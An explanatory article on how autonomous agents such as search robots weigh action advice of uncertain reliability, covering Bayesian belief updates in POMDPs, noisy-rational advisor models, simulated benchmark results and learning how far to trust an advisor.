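# How autonomous agents should weigh action advice of uncertain reliability

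## Advice to an agent that acts step by step

A search robot in a damaged building reaches a junction. The right-hand passage looks better on its map, but the operator outside tells it to go left. The operator may have seen something on another camera, or may be tired or looking at the plan of the wrong floor. Either way, the robot has to pick a passage, and it will face the same problem again a few metres further on.

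Researchers call the robot the agent, the system that chooses and carries out actions. The operator is the advisor, who only recommends actions, and "go left" is a suggestion. Depending on the field, the advisor may also be called a suggester, teacher, trainer or expert. The advisor's reliability is how strongly the suggestions favour actions that are good for the agent's goal. The uses proposed for such agents in *Learning to Trust* (Asmar and Kochenderfer, 2025) include search and rescue, and cars whose passengers notice hazards that the sensors miss. In both cases the advice can be better or worse than the agent's own judgement, and the agent has to decide how much weight to give it.

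### States, rewards and beliefs

The state is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, such as the positions of the robot and the survivor and which passages have collapsed. At each step the robot takes an action, receives a reward (a number, possibly negative) and enters a new state, which depends partly on chance. Suppose the robot loses 1 point for each move and earns 10 for reaching the survivor. A policy is a rule that gives an action for each state, and a good policy leads to a high total reward over the whole search, often with later rewards counting slightly less than early ones. If the robot can always see the state, this model is a Markov decision process, or MDP. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

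The action value, written Q(s,a), is the total reward the agent can expect from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. Say the survivor lies four moves away, starting with a left turn. Going left is worth 10 − 4 = 6 points. Going right is worth 4, because the robot wastes one move going in and another coming back. If the right-hand passage ended in a shaft that the robot could not climb out of, the robot would still lose only 1 point on the first step, but the action value of going right would be negative, since the robot would never earn the 10 points.

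A real search robot cannot see through walls, so it does not know the state. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) describes a robot in an office building that overshoots its turns and sometimes mistakes a corridor for a corner. A partially observable MDP, or POMDP, models such cases. It keeps the states, actions and rewards of an MDP, but the agent sees only imperfect signs of the state, called observations. The agent therefore keeps a belief, which assigns a probability to every possible state, and its policy maps beliefs to actions.

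The agent updates its belief with Bayes' rule. After a move, it works out how likely each state now is, multiplies that by the probability of the new observation in that state, and rescales the results to add up to one. Kaelbling and colleagues give an example with a row of four cells and the goal in the third. The robot is equally likely to start in each of the other three. It tries to move east, which works nine times in ten and otherwise sends it west, and it does not see the goal. Its belief is now 10% on the first cell, 45% on the second and 45% on the fourth. From the second cell it would most likely have reached the goal, so it probably started in the first cell or in the fourth, against the east wall.

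### One junction, one suggestion

Suppose the search is reduced to a single choice between two paths, and the agent is 70% sure that the right path is best. The advisor says left, and is correct 80% of the time whichever path is best. Either left is best and the advisor is correct (probability 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24), or right is best and the advisor is mistaken (0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14). The agent's confidence in right therefore falls to 0.14 / (0.24 + 0.14), or about 37%, and it should switch to left. If the advisor is correct only 65% of the time, the two probabilities become 0.195 and 0.245. Confidence in right then falls only to about 56%, so the agent should keep its original choice.

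With two options and equal stakes, the agent should follow a contrary suggestion when the advisor's accuracy, q, exceeds the agent's confidence in its own choice, p. Switching is better when (1 − p)q is greater than p(1 − q), which simplifies to q > p.

The same comparison appears in work on learning to defer, where a classifier decides whether to label a case itself or hand it to a human expert. According to *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026), the best rule is to defer when the expert's chance of being correct on that input is at least the classifier's confidence in its own top label. For several experts, the corresponding rule in *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (2022) is to choose whichever expert, or the classifier itself, is most likely to be correct.

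The rule is simple partly because the example hides some assumptions:

- The accuracy has to be the advisor's accuracy here and now. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity (the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared) was 82.7% in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. A fall of that size would carry an advisor across the threshold of an agent that was 75% sure.
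- The advisor's mistakes have to be independent of the agent's. If the operator is reading the same faulty map as the robot, the calculation counts one source twice.
- With more than two options the threshold depends on which action the advisor names. Suppose the agent puts 70% on right, 20% on left and 10% on straight ahead, and the advisor's mistakes fall evenly on the wrong options. "Left" should then win the agent over if the advisor is correct more than about 64% of the time, but "straight ahead" needs about 78%.

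The threshold also depends on how bad each mistake would be. Suppose a wrong left turn is twice as bad as a wrong right turn, perhaps because the floor on that side is weak. The agent should then go left only if left is more than twice as likely as right to be the best path. If it starts out 70% sure of right, it should follow advice to go left only from an advisor that is more than 82% accurate, so the 80% advisor no longer suffices. If a wrong right turn is twice as bad instead, the threshold drops to about 54% and the agent should follow even the 65% advisor.

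### The noisy-rational model

A fixed accuracy is a crude description of an advisor. Most people get a choice right more often when one option is clearly better, and slip more often when the options are close. The noisy-rational model (also called Boltzmann rationality) builds this in by tying each suggestion's probability to its action value:

$$P(\text{suggest } a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\lambda Q(s,a))}{\sum_{b} \exp(\lambda Q(s,b))}$$

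The number λ, the rationality coefficient, stands for reliability. Asmar and Kochenderfer illustrate it with three actions whose values are 5, 4 and 3:

| λ | Value 5 | Value 4 | Value 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | below 0.001 |

At λ = 0, the advisor's suggestions are random. At λ = 1, the advisor suggests the best action two-thirds of the time and makes bad mistakes less often than small ones. At λ = 5, it is almost never wrong.

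The advisor's accuracy depends only on differences in value between the options. If two options are one point apart, an accuracy of 80% corresponds to λ of about 1.4. The same advisor would be correct only about 53% of the time if the options were a tenth of a point apart, and more than 98% of the time if they were three points apart. λ therefore has meaning only relative to the reward scale. If every reward is multiplied by ten, an advisor with λ = 1 needs λ = 0.1 to behave as before.

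The meaning of β varies between papers. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) uses exp(Q/β), so its β is 1/λ and a large β means a random advisor. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) uses exp(β × reward), so a large β means a nearly perfect advisor.

This formula, the noisy-rational model, is used partly because it is convenient, and it has a long history in psychology and economics. Jeon and colleagues also derive it. They assume that a person's choices fall short of the best available reward by some given amount on average, and otherwise assume as little as possible (formally, they take the distribution with maximum entropy). A larger shortfall gives a lower coefficient.

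The noisy-rational model is not necessarily a good description of people. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out that there are other plausible accounts of noisy choice. Random-utility models, common in marketing research, assume that people pick the best option after random noise has been added to the values. Systematic error is a more worrying problem for advice. The noisy-rational model treats mistakes as independent, but an operator who holds the floor plan upside down will confuse left and right at every junction. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) addresses this by assigning probabilities to whole policies, so that a person's earlier actions help to predict later ones. But it also assumes that people are usually close to optimal, and both models may do poorly when someone is far from it. The noisy-rational model also cannot describe an advisor who prefers harmful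 actions, because when λ is zero or more, the worst advisor it allows is one who chooses at random.

### Why a sequence of decisions is harder

An operator who is correct 80% of the time, independently at each junction, has only about an 11% chance of getting ten junctions in a row right. How much that matters depends on whether the robot can turn back, which the one-step calculation leaves out.

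Advice also changes which states the agent reaches, which makes it hard to learn an advisor's reliability from results. If a robot follows a suggestion to go left and never finds out what was on the right, it cannot tell whether the suggestion was good or merely harmless. Delayed results can add to the difficulty. If the robot finds the survivor thirty moves after the suggestion, its own choices in between deserve some of the credit.

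Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2021), in *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty*, argue on related grounds that one-step rules are myopic. Handing a patient over to a clinician too late can do irreversible harm, and handing over too early wastes the clinician's time. Their method compares a future in which the clinician takes the present decision with one in which the machine takes it and the choice of whether to defer comes up again at the next step. Both futures allow for later handovers. The machine defers if the value of the first future, minus a fixed penalty for involving the clinician, is sufficiently likely to be higher than that of the second. This can mean deferring well before anything has visibly gone wrong.

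Asking for advice also has a downside. For a one-step decision about whether a classifier should pass a case to a second model, *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) requires the expected reduction in error to exceed the penalty for the handover. A robot may lose time by asking, and its surroundings may change in the meantime. In Tag, a simulated chase that Asmar and Kochenderfer use, the agent stands still while it asks, and its target keeps moving.

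### What a suggestion can tell the agent

In *Reinforcement learning with human advice*, Najar and Chetouani (2020) define advice as any teaching signal that a teacher can give without performing the task. This includes feedback on past actions and guidance about future ones, and instructions can be broad ("search the east wing") or narrow ("go left"). Even a narrow instruction like "go left" can carry quite different information in different cases.

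The operator may know something about the state, for example that a thermal camera shows a warm body on the left. The robot should then revise its belief about where the survivor is. Or the operator may know something about the goal. Perhaps the left wing holds a child whom the rescuers want out first, and the robot's reward doesn't reflect that. Milli and colleagues study this case, in which the human knows what the reward depends on and the robot has to infer it from orders. Here the robot was right about the state and should revise its goal. Finally, the suggestion may only propose an action. The operator might be following a habit or a hunch, or might just plan better from the same facts, and the robot can't tell what the reason was.

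Confusing information about the goal with information about the state leads to errors that continue after the junction. A robot that mistakes a message about priorities for one about location will become too sure that there is a survivor on the left, and may keep searching an empty wing. Information about the goal also tends to stay useful at later junctions, while information about the state becomes outdated as fires spread and people move.

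### Four ways to respond

The simplest response to advice is to follow every suggestion without weighing it. An agent that does this is a naive follower. It can do no better than its advisor, and it can do worse than the no-advice baseline, which is what the same agent achieves when it ignores all advice. Asmar and Kochenderfer found that naive followers fell below this baseline in all three of their simulated tasks when the advisor had λ = 1, even though such an advisor is far from random.

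A more cautious agent can mix the advice with its own judgement. A crude way to do this is to follow only a fixed fraction of the suggestions, which *Collaborative Decision Making Using Action Suggestions* (Asmar and Kochenderfer, 2022) uses for comparison. Learning agents have subtler options. In Najar and Chetouani's scheme, advice can add to the reward, change the action values, change the policy, or affect only the choice of action.

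The agent can also treat the suggestion as evidence, as in the one-step example, and then act on its updated belief. Consider a robot that is 60% sure of its choice at half of its junctions and 95% sure at the other half, with an advisor who is correct 80% of the time everywhere. On its own, the robot picks the best path 77.5% of the time. It is right 80% of the time if it always follows the advisor, and a little under 79% if it chooses between the two at random. If it weighs each suggestion against its confidence at that junction, it is right 87.5% of the time. But this requires a model of the advisor, including a figure for the advisor's reliability.

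The last response is to accept a suggestion only after a check. The robot might refuse any passage that its sensors mark as unstable, or any action that looks much worse than its own choice. In the example above, a robot that followed the advisor only when it was less than 80% sure would also score 87.5%. But a robot that rejects a suggestion this way learns nothing from it. The robot that was 95% sure would stay at 95%, whereas one that treated the suggestion as evidence would drop to about 83% and be more willing to turn back if the passage looked wrong. Still, a check can work without a model of the advisor, and it can stop hostile suggestions as well as careless ones if the agent's judgement is good enough to recognise the danger.

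## Treating a suggested action as evidence about the world

In 2022, Asmar and Kochenderfer introduced a method for agents that plan under uncertainty. The agent works out in which situations a suggested action would be the right one, and shifts its belief towards those situations. Their example is a pilot flying at low altitude who knows there is another aircraft to the left when an air traffic controller recommends a left turn. Some air traffic control services in the United States are only advisory, so the pilot still has to decide. Turning towards known traffic looks like a bad idea, so the pilot considers what would make it a good one, perhaps high ground ahead.

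Suppose the pilot had put the chance of high ground ahead at 5%. A controller who saw high ground would recommend a left turn 80% of the time, and one who saw none would do so only 2% of the time, because of traffic to the left. By Bayes' rule, the recommendation raises the pilot's estimate from 5% to about 68%. If the sky to the left were empty and controllers recommended left turns 20% of the time for routine reasons, the same recommendation would raise it only to about 17%. The recommendation is stronger evidence in the first case because controllers would rarely make it if the way ahead were clear.

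### The belief update

An agent in a POMDP already updates its belief after every observation. The method adds the suggestion as one more observation. Write h for everything that has happened up to and including the agent's latest action, o for the new sensor reading, σ for the suggestion and s′ for the new state. Bayes' rule gives

$$p(s' \mid h, o, \sigma) \propto p(\sigma \mid s', o, h)\; p(o \mid s', h)\; p(s' \mid h)$$

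The last two factors are the ordinary POMDP update. The sensor reading depends only on the new state and the latest action a, and the agent gets p(s′ | h) by projecting its old belief b forward through that action. The first factor is the difficult one, because in principle an advisor's words could depend on the whole history. Asmar and Kochenderfer assume that they depend only on the current state, which leaves

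$$b'(s') \propto p(\sigma \mid s')\; p(o \mid s', a) \sum_{s} p(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)$$

The agent makes its usual update, then multiplies each state's probability by how likely the suggestion would be in that state, and rescales. If no suggestion arrives, the agent skips the multiplication. The sensor reading and the suggestion can come in either order. Each additional advisor adds one more multiplication per state, so the computation grows linearly with the number of advisors.

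The agent still needs a value for p(σ | s′), the probability that the advisor would make suggestion σ in state s′, and it may know nothing about the advisor. Asmar and Kochenderfer's other main assumption is that the advisor and agent share a goal, so the agent can use its own policy in place of the advisor's. For each state, the agent works out what it would do if it knew it was in that state, and it expects the advisor to recommend roughly that.

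### Two models of the advisor

The simpler version, the scaled-rational model, has one parameter, τ. If π(s) is the action that the agent's policy picks in state s, and there are |A| actions in all, then

$$p(\sigma \mid s) = \begin{cases} \tau & \text{if } \sigma = \pi(s) \\ \dfrac{1-\tau}{|A|-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Consider an agent with five actions: four moves and one other. It thinks there is a 30% chance that west is the best move, 50% that it is north and 20% that it is east. Left to itself, it would go north. The advisor says "west". With τ = 0.75, the advisor would say this with probability 0.75 if west were best, and with probability 0.25 / 4 = 0.0625 if it were not. The three products are 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.225 for west, 0.5 × 0.0625 = 0.031 for north and 0.2 × 0.0625 = 0.0125 for east. Rescaled, they put west at about 0.84. Other values of τ give:

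| τ | West | North | East |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the suggestion | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

At τ = 0.25 the agent still goes north, but the suggestion has changed its beliefs. If the advisor says "west" again and nothing else has changed, the agent will rate west above north and switch to it.

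Asmar and Kochenderfer describe τ as the fraction of the time that the advisor acts rationally, with random suggestions otherwise, but in the formula τ is the advisor's accuracy. The two differ because a random suggestion is sometimes the best action. With five actions, an advisor who picks at random half the time is right 60% of the time. A purely random advisor has τ = 0.2, and its suggestions have no effect on the agent's belief. If τ is below 0.2, the agent would treat a suggestion as evidence against the suggested action.

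Their other version uses the noisy-rational model, in which the probability of a suggestion rises with its action value. Suppose that in the same example a step in the wrong direction loses two points, one to go and one to come back. With λ = 1, "west" raises the belief in west from 0.30 to 0.76, and with λ = 2 to 0.96. If a wrong step loses only half a point, λ = 1 raises it only to 0.41. The scaled-rational model treats a slightly inefficient suggestion and a disastrous one as equally likely mistakes, but it requires only the agent's policy, while the noisy-rational model requires a value for every action in every state.

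### Tag and RockSample

Asmar and Kochenderfer tested both models in two small simulated tasks. In one, Tag, the agent chases an opponent around a grid and can either move in one of four directions or try to tag. It loses 1 point for each move, gains 10 for a successful tag and loses 10 for a failed one. The agent knows its own position but sees the opponent only when both are in the same cell. The opponent moves away 80% of the time and otherwise stays put. In the original version, the opponent often wasted its move by running into a wall. Asmar and Kochenderfer removed this behavior, which makes their version a little harder, so their scores are not comparable with those in other papers.

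In RockSample, a robot crosses a grid of rocks. It knows where the rocks are but not which are good and which are bad. The robot earns 10 points for sampling a good rock, loses 10 for sampling a bad one, and earns 10 for leaving the grid. It can check a rock remotely with a sensor that becomes less accurate with distance. RockSample(7,8) has a 7 × 7 grid, eight rocks and no penalty for using the sensor. RockSample(8,4) has an 8 × 8 grid, four rocks placed near the corners, a shorter-ranged sensor and a 1-point penalty per check.

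The advisor in the main experiment knows the true state and at every step names the action that the agent's own policy would take with that knowledge. All the agents use the same policy and differ only in how they treat the advice. Besides the no-advice baseline, they include naive followers that obey either every suggestion or a fixed fraction, without changing their beliefs. The other agents update their beliefs with one of the two models and then act as their policy dictates. For comparison, there is also an agent that sees the state itself. The numbers in brackets are average suggestions per run:

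| Agent | Tag | RockSample(7,8) | RockSample(8,4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | −10.7 | 21.5 | 10.1 |
| Sees the state | −1.7 | 28.4 | 16.7 |
| Naive, follows all | −1.6 (3.7) | 28.5 (15.3) | 16.9 (8.4) |
| Naive, follows half | −6.8 (15.2) | 23.8 (15.1) | 12.7 (7.8) |
| Scaled-rational, τ = 0.99 | −1.8 (3.1) | 27.4 (6.4) | 16.4 (2.8) |
| Scaled-rational, τ = 0.5 | −3.6 (3.9) | 27.0 (7.8) | 16.3 (3.2) |
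| Noisy-rational, λ = 5 | −1.8 (3.2) | 27.5 (7.8) | 16.4 (4.6) |
| Noisy-rational, λ = 1 | −2.4 (3.6) | 26.8 (10.6) | 16.2 (5.2) |

With a perfect advisor, always obeying is best, and the naive follower does as well as the agent that sees the state. The agents that weigh advice come close. In RockSample(8,4), the scaled-rational agent with τ = 0.99 scores 16.4 with 2.8 suggestions, while the naive follower scores 16.9 with 8.4.

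Asmar and Kochenderfer counted only suggestions that differed from what the agent was about to do, so 2.8 is the number of disagreements per run, and the advisor sent many more messages than that. The drop still reflects a difference in how the robots use advice. When the advisor steers the scaled-rational robot towards a far corner, the robot concludes that the rock there is probably good and keeps heading for it without further prompting. The naive follower takes one step that way with its beliefs unchanged, then plans to turn back, so the advisor has to correct it again. In Tag the drop is much smaller, from 3.7 to 3.1, probably because the opponent keeps moving and information about its position soon becomes outdated.

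Belief-updating agents lose little by undertrusting a perfect advisor. In RockSample(8,4), lowering τ from 0.99 to 0.5 loses only 0.1 points, whereas a naive follower that obeys half the time loses 4.2. The updating agent learns from every disagreement with the advisor, and a few disagreements are enough to establish which rocks are good, while the naive follower learns nothing from suggestions it doesn't follow.

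### Missing, random and overrated advice

A human operator cannot comment on every step. When Asmar and Kochenderfer let through only a fraction of the all-knowing advisor's messages in Tag, the updating agents earned more reward than the naive follower and met fewer disagreements per step. This is expected, because an updating agent's belief retains what it learned from a suggestion during later steps without advice, while the naive follower uses each suggestion only once.

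They also replaced a growing share of the suggestions with random ones in Tag and RockSample(8,4). The naive follower's score fell steeply, but the updating agents still beat the no-advice baseline when more than half of the suggestions were random. That is a good result, but the test is easier than it sounds. With five actions, an advisor who is random 60% of the time still names the best one 52% of the time, and the errors are spread over the other four. Such errors tend to cancel out because they don't keep pointing to the same wrong state.

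The agents did well in these tests even with settings that assumed a nearly perfect advisor, but later results show that this does not hold everywhere. In *Learning to Trust*, Asmar and Kochenderfer paired agents that assumed one value of λ with advisors who had another, and added RockSample(7,8). An agent that assumed λ = 5 when the advisor had λ = 1 scored 15.0 there, while an agent without advice scored 21.6 and one that correctly assumed λ = 1 scored 23.6. The opposite mistake did much less harm. With an advisor who had λ = 5, an agent that assumed λ = 1 scored 26.9, compared with 27.9 for the correct setting. Overtrust probably did more damage because eight rocks leave the robot many routes of similar value, so a mediocre advisor often suggests a poor one, and the overtrusting agent treats each mistaken suggestion as strong evidence about the rocks.

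Based on these numbers, a low guess is better if the reliability has to be fixed in advance. An agent can also estimate λ while it works, so it has much less need to guess.

### Advisors who do not know the true state

The update treats a suggestion as though the advisor could see the state. Most real advisors have only a belief about it. In an appendix, Asmar and Kochenderfer gave the advisor in RockSample(8,4) an imperfect belief about the rocks. The left-hand column shows the probability that the advisor initially gives to a good rock being good, and then to a bad rock being good:

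| Advisor's initial belief | Naive, follows all | Scaled-rational, τ = 0.99 | Noisy-rational, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% / 0% | 16.8 | 16.5 | 16.4 |
| 100% / 50% | 16.0 | 15.2 | 15.4 |
| 75% / 25% | 13.7 | 14.6 | 13.7 |
| 50% / 0% | 13.3 | 14.1 | 13.4 |
| 50% / 25% | 12.9 | 12.7 | 13.2 |
| 50% / 50% | 10.1 | 10.1 | 10.1 |

Partial knowledge still helps a lot. Even an advisor who can only tell good rocks from bad at 75% to 25% adds more than 3 points to the baseline of 10.1. But partial knowledge weakens the case for updating beliefs instead of simply obeying. Neither approach consistently earns more reward, and updating no longer saves suggestions. With the 75% / 25% advisor, the naive follower disagrees with the advice 3.0 times per run and the scaled-rational agent 3.2 times.

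Part of the trouble may be that the method can hardly use advice to check a rock. An advisor who is unsure about a rock will sensibly suggest checking it, but the agent interprets suggestions by working out what it would do if it knew the state, in which case it would never need to check anything. Under the scaled-rational model, "check that rock" is therefore equally unlikely in every state, so the suggestion leaves the agent's belief unchanged and the agent carries on with its plan, whereas a naive follower would at least have checked the rock.

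These advisors had vague beliefs, but none leaned the wrong way. A confidently mistaken advisor is a harder case, and τ matters more than it did with a perfect one. Suppose the robot is standing on a rock in RockSample(8,4), thinks it equally likely to be good or bad, and is about to check it at a penalty of 1 point. The advisor wrongly believes the rock is good and says "sample". There are nine actions, so with τ = 0.99 the robot becomes 99.9% sure that the rock is good. A check no longer seems worth 1 point, so the robot samples the rock and loses 10. With τ = 0.5 it becomes only 89% sure. An 11% risk of losing 10 points is an expected loss of 1.1 points, slightly more than the 1-point penalty for a reliable check, so the robot checks first and finds that the rock is bad.

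Repetition makes this worse. If an operator glances once at the wrong camera and then says "west" three times, the update treats these as three independent observations. In the five-action example with τ = 0.5, the belief in west climbs from 30% to 63%, 87% and 96%, although only the first increase is based on an observation.

The advisor doesn't have to fit the model exactly for its advice to help. In one test in *Learning to Trust*, the advisor in Tag worked like a crude external sensor and did not compute action values. It said "north", "west" or "east" only when the opponent was within two cells of that wall and the agent was outside that area, and otherwise said nothing. Asmar and Kochenderfer let the agents ask for this advice and interpret it with the noisy-rational model. An agent that assumed λ = 5 scored −7.5 and one that assumed λ = 1 scored −9.1, compared with about −10.8 without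 advice. The rule happened to agree with the model on the main point, which is that people say "west" when the target is in the west.

### Advisors who react to the agent

The update also assumes that the agent's earlier actions do not influence the suggestion. Asmar and Kochenderfer acknowledge that they sometimes do, but consider the assumption reasonable in many cases. It fails most obviously when the advisor defers to the agent. Say the search robot is 60% sure that left is best and starts turning left. The operator sees this, thinks the robot has detected something, and says "left". If the robot treats this as independent advice from an operator who is right 80% of the time, its confidence rises to 86%, even though the advice was based only on its own turn and gave it no new information.

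Hamdi, Solman and colleagues (2014), in *Social Learning in a Human Society*, call this "data incest" and looked for it in an experiment with 18 pairs of students. The partners took turns judging which of two arrays of circles had the larger average diameter, and each saw the other's latest answer before giving their own. In 79% of 1,658 trials, the answers followed a pattern in which one partner's choice influenced the other's, which then seemed to confirm the first. The pairs ended in agreement in 66% of trials, but when they agreed they were right only about half the time, so their agreement was no evidence that the answer was correct. The task was deliberately very hard, and the experimenters couldn't see what each student had privately perceived, so they couldn't tell how often double counting changed a judgement.

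In the 2022 experiments, the agents skipped the belief update whenever the suggestion matched the action they were about to take. This saved computing time and made little difference in Tag and RockSample. It also means that an operator who merely echoes the robot's choice would have no effect on its belief. However, skipping the update discards honest confirmation, which Asmar and Kochenderfer expect to be important in other tasks.

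People also adjust their teaching to the learner. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked online participants to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain cells. The dog behaved badly, passably or well in the first two rounds. In the third round, it took the same passable route in every case, which was safe but slow. Participants rated the first step of that route on a scale from −50 to 50. Although the state and action were identical, the average rating was +9.8 if the dog had behaved badly before, −18.3 if it had behaved passably and −10.8 if it had behaved well.

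These were ratings of past actions, so they don't show directly that suggestions shift in the same way, but they might. For example, an operator who has watched a robot scrape along the walls may send it down the wide corridor, even though the narrow one is quicker and unobstructed. A robot that assumes the advice depends only on the state will conclude that something is blocking the narrow corridor.

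Asmar and Kochenderfer's method assumes that the advisor shares the agent's goal, and they say it is "not resilient to bad actors". If the advisor were hostile, the agent's beliefs would shift towards whatever false picture of the world best explained the suggestions, and they would shift faster the more the agent trusted the advisor.

### Coordinating through suggestions alone

In later work, Asmar and Kochenderfer criticise their 2022 method for treating suggestions as if they depended on the true state. *Efficient Multiagent Planning via Shared Action Suggestions* (Asmar and Kochenderfer, 2026) instead treats a suggestion as evidence about what the advisor believes. It considers a team of agents that share one reward but have their own observations. Planning for such a team is extremely hard if its members cannot communicate. If they could share every observation, they could plan as a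 single agent with many sensors. Asmar and Kochenderfer look for a substitute that needs less communication, in which each agent tells the others only which joint action (one action per team member) it would recommend.

Each agent is an advisor to the others, and one of them acts as coordinator. At every step, the coordinator does the following:

1. It keeps a list of the beliefs that each teammate might hold, given the observations that the teammate could have made so far.
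2. When a teammate's suggestion arrives, it looks up what the teammate's policy would recommend under each belief on the list, and deletes every belief that would have led to a different suggestion.
3. It combines its own belief with those that remain, chooses the combined belief that the most possible histories lead to, and looks up the best joint action for it.
4. The team carries out that action, and the coordinator extends each list to cover every observation that the teammate could now have made.

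The deletions keep the lists manageable. Asmar and Kochenderfer give an example with three agents, each with two actions and three possible observations. If the coordinator doesn't know what its teammates did, one belief about a teammate becomes 12 after one step and 144 after two. The first suggestion in the example cuts the 12 to 2. If the coordinator knows which joint action the team took, each belief branches into only three.

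The coordinator combines beliefs by multiplying the agents' probabilities for each state and rescaling the results to sum to 1. If one agent is 80% sure that a door is safe and another is 70% sure, the combined belief is about 90%. This is correct if their evidence is independent and they started out undecided. If both had started with the same belief favoring one state, multiplying would count that belief twice, which is a milder form of the problem with the echoing operator. In most of the tests, combining beliefs this way caused no measurable loss compared with pooling the actual observations, although the team did slightly worse when meeting on a 2 × 2 grid.

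The table shows average rewards on some of the test problems. Two are harder variants that Asmar and Kochenderfer created because, in several of the originals, one agent could direct the whole team almost as well from its own observations as from everyone's.

| Task | All observations shared | Suggestions only | One agent directs all | Messages ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger, 2 agents | 59.5 | 58.5 | 34.3 | −68.1 |
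| Broadcast channel, 2 agents | 9.4 | 9.4 | 9.4 | 7.6 |
| Box pushing, 2 agents | 222.9 | 223.0 | 199.6 | 163.6 |
| Mars rover, unknown start, 2 agents | 23.9 | 19.8 | 16.4 | 15.3 |
| Meeting among 27 cells, 2 agents | 2.2 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

In Tiger, where the agents hear noisy signs of which door hides a tiger and must open the other one together, suggestions provide nearly all the benefit of full sharing. The last column makes suggestions look better than they are, because each agent in that column acts as if it controlled the whole team. The best published methods for teams that cannot communicate score 13.5 in Tiger and 224.4 in box pushing, so in box pushing suggestions do no better than careful planning beforehand.

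In the Mars rover problem, the coordinator couldn't always tell from a suggested action what its teammate believed, because the same action can be the best choice under quite different beliefs. When Asmar and Kochenderfer let the agents send a more specific message, which identified the region of beliefs behind the recommendation, the reward rose from 19.8 to 23.9 and matched full sharing. With the action alone, the coordinator's list never grew beyond about two beliefs on average, but choosing the wrong one substantially reduced the reward. In a version of box pushing with less accurate sensors, the list usually reached its limit of 200 beliefs, yet the team scored 199.8, compared with 204.3 under full sharing. Whether the remaining beliefs require different actions seems to matter more than how many there are.

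The newer method depends on much stronger assumptions than the 2022 method. It assumes that messages always arrive intact, that the agents start from the same belief, that every agent has an exact copy of its teammates' policies, and that everyone carries out the joint action. The advance planning also grows exponentially with the size of the team. Asmar and Kochenderfer name inexact policy copies and teammates who don't carry out the joint action as open problems, and they hope to extend the approach to teams that include people. People would be difficult teammates because the newer method deletes a belief when a suggestion doesn't fit it, so a single careless suggestion can permanently remove the true belief from the list. The 2022 update only makes a state less likely when a suggestion doesn't fit it, and later evidence can make that state likely again.

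## Learning how reliable the advisor is

The belief update in the previous section needs a value for the advisor's reliability, which an agent with a new advisor doesn't have. In *Learning to Trust*, Asmar and Kochenderfer let the agent learn this value as it goes. They model the advisor as one of five types, each a value of the rationality coefficient λ (0, 1, 2, 5 or 10), and add the type to the hidden state. The agent then holds a probability for every combination of state and type, such as "the third rock is good and the advisor has λ = 5".

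### One update for the world and the advisor

When a sensor reading o and a suggestion σ arrive, the agent revises all of these probabilities together:

$$b'(s', \lambda') \propto p(o \mid a, s')\; p(\sigma \mid s', \lambda') \sum_{s,\,\lambda} p(s', \lambda' \mid s, \lambda, a)\, b(s, \lambda)$$

This is the earlier update with λ added to the state. In the simplest version, the world may change from one step to the next, but the advisor's type stays fixed. The factor p(σ | s′, λ′) comes from the noisy-rational formula, so a suggestion that would be foolish in state s′ makes higher types less likely relative to lower ones in that state. The agent's trust in the advisor is the probability of each type, summed over all states.

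Five advisor types make the state space five times larger, and planning in a POMDP already takes a lot of computation. In RockSample(7,8), the robot can be in 49 cells and the eight rocks can be good or bad in 256 ways, which makes 12,544 states, or 62,720 with the types. Because the robot always knows which cell it is in, Asmar and Kochenderfer use a mixed observable MDP, which separates the visible part of the state from the hidden part. The agent then needs probabilities only for the 256 × 5 = 1,280 combinations of rocks and types. The amount of computation depends mainly on the size of the hidden part, so including the types remains practical. A second advisor with its own type would make the hidden part five times larger again.

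### The same surprising suggestion, twice

Suppose a robot assigns a 70% chance to the left path being best and a 30% chance to the right path. It assigns equal chances to its advisor being reliable (correct 90% of the time) or random (correct 50% of the time). The advisor says "right" twice, and nothing changes in between.

| | Before | After one "right" | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left is best, advisor reliable | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
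| Left is best, advisor random | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Right is best, advisor reliable | 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| Right is best, advisor random | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| **Belief in right** | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| **Trust in the advisor** | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

The first suggestion makes "right" more likely in the robot's view, but it also lowers the robot's trust in the advisor. This is because, given what the robot believed, a reliable advisor had only a 34% chance of saying "right", compared with 50% for a random one. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) gives an everyday example. A text message from a relative asking for money makes people worry about the relative, but the same message from an acquaintance makes them suspect a scam.

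Trust recovers after the second suggestion because the robot's beliefs about the path and the advisor are now linked. If right is best, the advisor is probably reliable (64%), and if left is best, the advisor is probably random (17% reliable). A reliable advisor who has said "right" once would say it again about 74% of the time, compared with 50% for a random one. The robot has to store the whole table to use this link. If it kept only the two totals, 0.50 for the path and 0.40 for the advisor, the second suggestion would leave its trust at 0.40.

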